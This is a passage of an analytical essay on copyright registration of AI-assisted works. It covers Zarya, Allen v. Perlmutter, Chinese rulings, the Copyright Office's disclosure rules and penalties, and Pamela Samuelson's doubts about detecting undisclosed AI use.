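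The Office limited the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is clearly perceptible and separable from the rest, in an annotation quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). That wording could cause problems because a system that turns a sketch into a realistic face may redraw every line. The composition would still be recognizably the artist's, but little of the sketch would be literally unaltered. Kashtanova could reply that an artist determines the pose and composition of the final picture by drawing it, just as a photographer does by posing a sitter. The Office's approach protects that contribution as long as it remains visible, but does not protect the shading and texture that follow from it.

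Kashtanova may not gain much from the registration either. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works*, explains that protection in the output overlaps with protection in the original sketch. Kashtanova could already have sued someone who copied the sketch. Still, registering the output makes it clearer that a copier cannot avoid liability by taking the same composition from the Midjourney version.

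A user can also work on the picture after the system generates it. The Office will protect creative changes and arrangements, as it did in *Zarya*, and by January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. A year later, the government said the Office had registered thousands of works created using AI. Midjourney also lets users change an image by selecting part of it and regenerating only that part with a modified prompt. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, reports that the Office expects some of the resulting works to be original enough to protect.

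This concession is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against prompts. Asking for a different hat can contribute to authorship when the user selects the hat in an existing picture, but the same words in the first prompt count only as an idea. The difference must be that the user has decided what stays, where the change goes and when the picture is finished. After enough such decisions, the process resembles the painter's way of working, which the dice comparison leaves out.

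### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen is testing the Office's view of prompts in a Colorado federal court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at a state fair, and he applied to register it on September 21, 2022, without mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked him how he had made the picture. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, used Midjourney to generate variations on an image he liked, and then corrected flaws in Photoshop and increased the resolution.

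An examiner accepted that Allen had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering his own contributions if he disclaimed the rest. He refused because he wanted the whole picture registered. After two unsuccessful requests for reconsideration, he sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favor, comparing his use of AI to using a camera (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter*). Professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief on September 3 (Artificial Inventor Project, *Allen v Perlmutter*).

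Allen's argument from photography is serious. He invoked *Sarony* (1884), the leading case on machines and authorship, and argued that luck plays a part in many protected photographs. He also cited an article claiming that the photographer, Sarony, relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If so, Sarony may himself have worked partly by giving instructions.

In its January 2026 reply, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using a machine does not rule out authorship, but argued that Allen had described nothing equivalent to Sarony's work on the pose, costume and light. His prompts covered genre, tone, colors, composition and the like, which the government regards as ideas. Courts also do not give photographers rights in everything the camera captures. The government responded to the point about assistants by saying that the Supreme Court had not considered them. That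 is a correct reading of the case, but it doesn't explain why directing an assistant should count. A better answer would be that a photographer can watch the assistant move a lamp and have it moved back.

The government's best evidence comes from Midjourney's own instructions, which advise users to keep prompts short and warn that anything left out "will be randomized". A request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. In one example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye color. The details that copyright could protect came from the system rather than the user.

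Allen damaged his own case by refusing to disclose his prompts, so nobody can check how closely the picture followed them. He compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick. His 624 attempts do not help him much either, since they are evidence of effort, and the Office can say that he needed so many because he had so little control.

The government overstates its case when it writes that at each stage Allen could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. By its own account, the variations feature produced four new images similar in style and composition to the one he chose, so his choice affected what came next. In a footnote, the government sets aside models released since early 2025 that can edit images in response to plain English. A ruling against Allen would therefore offer little guidance on a user who gives a newer system a long series of instructions, such as to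 lower the horizon, remove a figure and change the light.

The judge, William Martínez, must interpret the Copyright Act independently, but the government argues that he should defer to the Office's findings of fact. It also argues that even if Allen wins, the court should send his application back to the Office for reconsideration instead of ordering it to register the picture. Law360's latest item on the case, dated January 20, 2026, reports the government's filing, not a ruling.

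### The Chinese decisions

Some commentators told the Copyright Office that the United States would be disadvantaged if other countries gave users rights in AI outputs. Samuelson reports that the Office was unpersuaded and believes an international consensus is emerging in favor of requiring human creation. Chinese courts have applied that requirement in different ways.

The two decisions Samuelson discussed in her 2020 *Communications of the ACM* column differed on whether copyright protects AI-generated text. In *Feilin v. Baidu*, Baidu had republished parts of a report on court cases in Beijing's film and entertainment industry, which Feilin had generated with software. The court held that AI-generated text has no human author and no copyright, but Feilin still won because he had modified the output and colored some of the drawings by hand. In *Tencent v. Yinxin*, the court protected an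 automatically generated article about the stock market and treated Tencent as its author. Samuelson called the second ruling "seemingly inconsistent" with the first.

The claimant in *Feilin* won because of what he did to the output afterward, which fits the American approach well. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a Beijing court went further and protected an image that a user had obtained by prompting. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused the same claim unless the user could point to a drawing, an arrangement or creative edits. The disagreement is about whether prompting alone can be enough, which is also the question in Allen's case.

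### Samuelson's missing threshold

Samuelson's columns give no fixed threshold for how much a user must contribute to be an author, such as a number of prompts, a share of a picture or an amount of editing. The closest she came in 2020 was her comment on *Feilin* that "human tinkering" with AI-generated documents might qualify for copyright.

Samuelson's point that users often edit outputs is compatible with the Office's policy, but she used changes that make an output fit for sale as a reason to prefer the user over other possible owners. The Office protects only the changes that are creative. Removing a sixth finger may be necessary to sell a picture, yet add almost no expression. If someone had to own the whole picture in Allen's case, Samuelson's rule would favor him as the user, while the Office offered to consider only his own additions.

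Samuelson's March 2024 Communications of the ACM column describes a comment that she, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman submitted to the Copyright Office about labeling AI-generated material. They acknowledged that the line between AI-generated and human-generated work "may sometimes be difficult to draw" when, for example, a person enters prompts, reviews the results and then edits the text.

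## Disclosing AI use when the Office cannot detect it

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants, including those registering an edited output, to disclose AI-generated content on the application form and briefly explain what a human author contributed. The guidance took effect on March 16, about three weeks after the *Zarya* letter. The Office bases this requirement on the Copyright Act, which lets the Register ask for any information that bears on whether a copyright exists, who owns it or how long it lasts.

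### Filling in the form

The applicant must use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no space for excluding AI material. Under "Author Created", the applicant claims only what a person contributed, such as the text of an illustrated book. Someone who has creatively arranged human and AI-generated material can claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" and state which material AI generated. Applicants should not list an AI system, or the company behind it, as an author merely because they used it.

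The disclaimer goes under "Material Excluded", where a short description such as "artwork generated by AI" is enough. Applicants who don't know what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them. They submit the complete work, including the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

Applicants need not disclose AI material that is "de minimis", or trivial. Two officials, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, explained the test in the U.S. Copyright Office's June 2023 webinar, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. The applicant asks whether copyright could protect the AI's contribution on its own if a person had made it. If so, the applicant must disclose it.

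Bertin showed a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If he had drawn the car and the deer and AI had generated the forest, he would have to disclose the forest. He would not have to mention using AI to sharpen the picture or turn the background from green to blue. A novelist who asks AI for character names and plot ideas, then writes the whole book herself, has nothing to disclose. But a children's author who gets stuck on his rhymes six or seven times, and takes two lines from AI each time, must disclaim those lines.

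Originality requires so little creativity that even small contributions cross this threshold, and Kasunic would not express it as a number of words, pixels or notes. The Office is much less strict about how detailed the disclosure must be. The children's author may write "some text generated by AI" without identifying the lines, which Bertin described as "putting a flag on the registration". This saves authors tedious work, but a reader who wants to copy a couplet cannot tell from the record whether anyone owns it.

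Authors can avoid the problem by registering the human version before they use AI. Kasunic gave the example of an author who writes a book in Spanish and translates it into English with AI. The author can register the Spanish text and sue anyone who copies the English, because copying the translation also infringes the original.

### Corrections and penalties

An applicant who forgot to mention AI material in a pending application should contact the Office so that staff can add a note for the examiner. After registration, the owner can file a supplementary registration that describes the human contribution and disclaims the rest. The original certificate stays on the record with its own date, and a court can decide which date applies.

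It is less clear how strongly the Office insists that owners correct old registrations. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) describes the duty to disclose as retroactive, and under the guidance, owners who fail to correct the record risk losing the benefits of registration. Kasunic was milder, saying the Office was not generally reopening earlier registrations or requiring new disclosures for works submitted before March 16, 2023. He called a correction a "judgment call", most useful to an owner who expects to sue.

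If the Office learns that an applicant omitted essential information, it can cancel the registration or, if the work also contains human authorship, add a note limiting the claim. A court can disregard a registration in an infringement suit only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused the application had it known. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), willful blindness counts as knowledge, but an honest misunderstanding of the rules does not. Chauvet and Mottahed point out that knowingly making a false statement of material fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

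These rules give most authors a good reason to be honest. A novelist who used AI for one chapter loses little by disclaiming it, and Kasunic said that disclosure "only occasionally" leads to a refusal. Someone who generated an entire novel from a prompt has less reason to be honest, because disclosure leaves nothing to register. If the book sells well, a possible fine of $2,500 is a weak deterrent.

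### Samuelson's objection

The penalties matter only if somebody discovers the AI use. In her July 2020 Communications of the ACM column, Samuelson thought it unlikely that the Office or judges could generally tell AI outputs from human work. She introduced this point with "moreover" shortly after her reasons for preferring the user as owner, so she may have meant it as another reason. She did not say how it would support the user's claim. In her 2025 column, she mentioned only registration officials and treated the difficulty as a problem for the Office in enforcing the human authorship requirement. She added that it was "unclear if the Office will sanction persons" who claim outputs as their own creations.

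Samuelson's example was Thaler, who she said could have obtained his registration certificate by not disclosing the machine's role. She is very probably right, since an examiner would have seen only a picture and the name of a human author. But hiding the machine's role would not have served Thaler's purpose, and he would have had to name himself as the author of a picture he had credited to his machine.

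The Office's experience supports her. Kasunic acknowledged that it took Kashtanova's first application for *Zarya* at face value. In its January 2026 brief on Allen's picture, the Office conceded that the AI material was "not obvious from an inspection of the deposit", the copy Allen had submitted. It discovered the AI use in both cases only through publicity. An applicant who avoids attention would be much harder to catch.

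### Taking applicants at their word

The Office has never been able to verify who made most of the works it registers. An examiner cannot tell from a watercolor, for example, whether the applicant or her sister painted it. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and, as Chauvet and Mottahed explain, generally accepts the facts in them unless they are implausible or conflict with what the Office or the public knows.

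A dispute over the mobile game *Melon Sandbox* shows how this can go wrong even without AI. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) told a federal court in California that it had registered 22 pictures to a company called Iviliia, which said it had acquired them from the artist by written agreement. An examiner had asked about the arrangement behind the first four and accepted the answer. Another company, Ducky, says it owns the game and that Iviliia never had any rights in the artwork. Ducky alleges that Iviliia used the registrations to extort settlements and license fees from third parties and to request the game's removal from app stores. The Office said it would have refused the applications if it had known that Iviliia did not own the rights when it applied.

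Samuelson's objection therefore applies to registration in general, but AI makes the problem worse. Ducky had a competing claim to defend, whereas no other artist can come forward when someone falsely claims authorship of a picture that Midjourney generated. The most likely challenger is then someone the supposed owner has accused of copying.

A defendant in an infringement suit has better tools than an examiner for detecting AI use. Judges may be no better at recognizing AI outputs by eye, but they can order the owner to produce drafts and account records, and to testify under oath about how the work was made. This is a good answer to Samuelson's 2020 remark about judges, if the case gets that far. The defendant needs a reason to look and starts at a disadvantage, because courts presume that the facts in a registration certificate are correct and the copyright is valid. Many people who receive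 a demand for a modest fee will pay it rather than go to court.

A defendant who claims that AI made a work needs evidence that it did, not just that it could have. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* describes a case in which a defendant who had copied a photograph argued that AI could have made it. The court ruled for the photograph's owner.

### Cases since the guidance

There seems to be no public case since March 16, 2023 in which the Office canceled a registration, or a court penalized its owner, for undisclosed AI use. The *Zarya* cancellation came a few weeks earlier and was still the only example Chauvet and Mottahed gave in 2025. Even so, the Office left both Kashtanova and Allen free to apply to register their own contributions.

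In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office cited *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material created by another person. The government would have had good reason to cite a similar ruling about AI if it had known of one.

Undisclosed AI use may still have come up in less prominent lawsuits. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists dozens of the Office's replies to courts about allegedly inaccurate registrations, up to April 2026, but gives only case names and dates. One of the Office's latest replies, *Cynthia Foss v. Marvic, Inc* (2026), concerns a builder's brochure. The claimant allegedly failed to disclose that the brochure's text, photos and layout came from someone else.

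Samuelson's doubt about sanctions therefore remains reasonable. Many applicants do disclose their use of AI. The Office knew of fewer than 100 applications with AI-generated content in June 2023, and that number later grew into the thousands. But these figures exclude applicants who did not disclose their use of AI, so they do not help to estimate how common false claims are.

### Labels for different purposes

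Reliable labels on AI outputs would make an examiner's job easier. In its August 2023 request for comments on AI, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) asked whether the law should require such labels. Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman replied that any rule should fit a specific public purpose, because different purposes need different labels and thresholds for applying them.

In her March 2024 Communications of the ACM column, Samuelson recounts an argument that uses the iPhone's "portrait mode" as an example. A machine learning algorithm determines significant aesthetic features of these photos, so they count as AI-generated under some definitions. Yet consumers have no obvious interest in seeing them all labeled, and many iPhone users would object. By contrast, readers of a news report with a picture of the Pope in a white puffy jacket need to know that the picture is fake, but it matters far less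 which tools someone used to make it.

For the same reason, a copyright disclaimer would make a poor public warning. The Office wants to know what the applicant can own, so it would probably treat portrait mode as trivial, like sharpening a picture. A hoaxer who faked the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket by hand would have no AI use to disclose to the Office, but the public would need a warning just as much.

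Labels would not stop determined applicants from hiding their use of AI either. Adobe recommended widespread adoption of its system, which attaches to an image a record of the AI tool and the editing. But some developers told the Office that watermarks, another way of marking outputs, are easy to remove, and that it may be difficult to find out who removed them.

Samuelson's column covers what the three scholars wrote about labels and keeping records of training data. She deliberately left out the copyrightability of outputs, so the column does not show whether their comment also addressed it.

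### Code, music, novels and logos

An honor system does little harm when the outputs have little commercial value. Samuelson doubts that Thaler or Kashtanova will become rich from theirs, but in 2025 she listed others that were becoming commercially significant. Programmers work more efficiently with Copilot, an AI coding tool, music platforms carry computer-generated music, and Amazon sells computer-generated novels. People who might once have hired a graphic artist can generate a logo or a picture for a blog.

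A false certificate for a generated song could let its holder charge for music that anyone may legally copy, much as Iviliia allegedly charged for artwork it did not own. False certificates would also put honest competitors at a disadvantage, because a publisher who disclaims the text of a generated novel cannot stop a rival edition, while one who claims to have written it can threaten to sue.

Disclosure may be hardest to enforce for code. Companies often keep their source code private, so outsiders cannot examine it for signs of AI use. Programmers may also accept, rewrite and delete Copilot's suggestions without recording which lines came from it. Even a company that wants to be honest may then be able to disclaim only "some" of its code, leaving a court to work out which parts the company owns.
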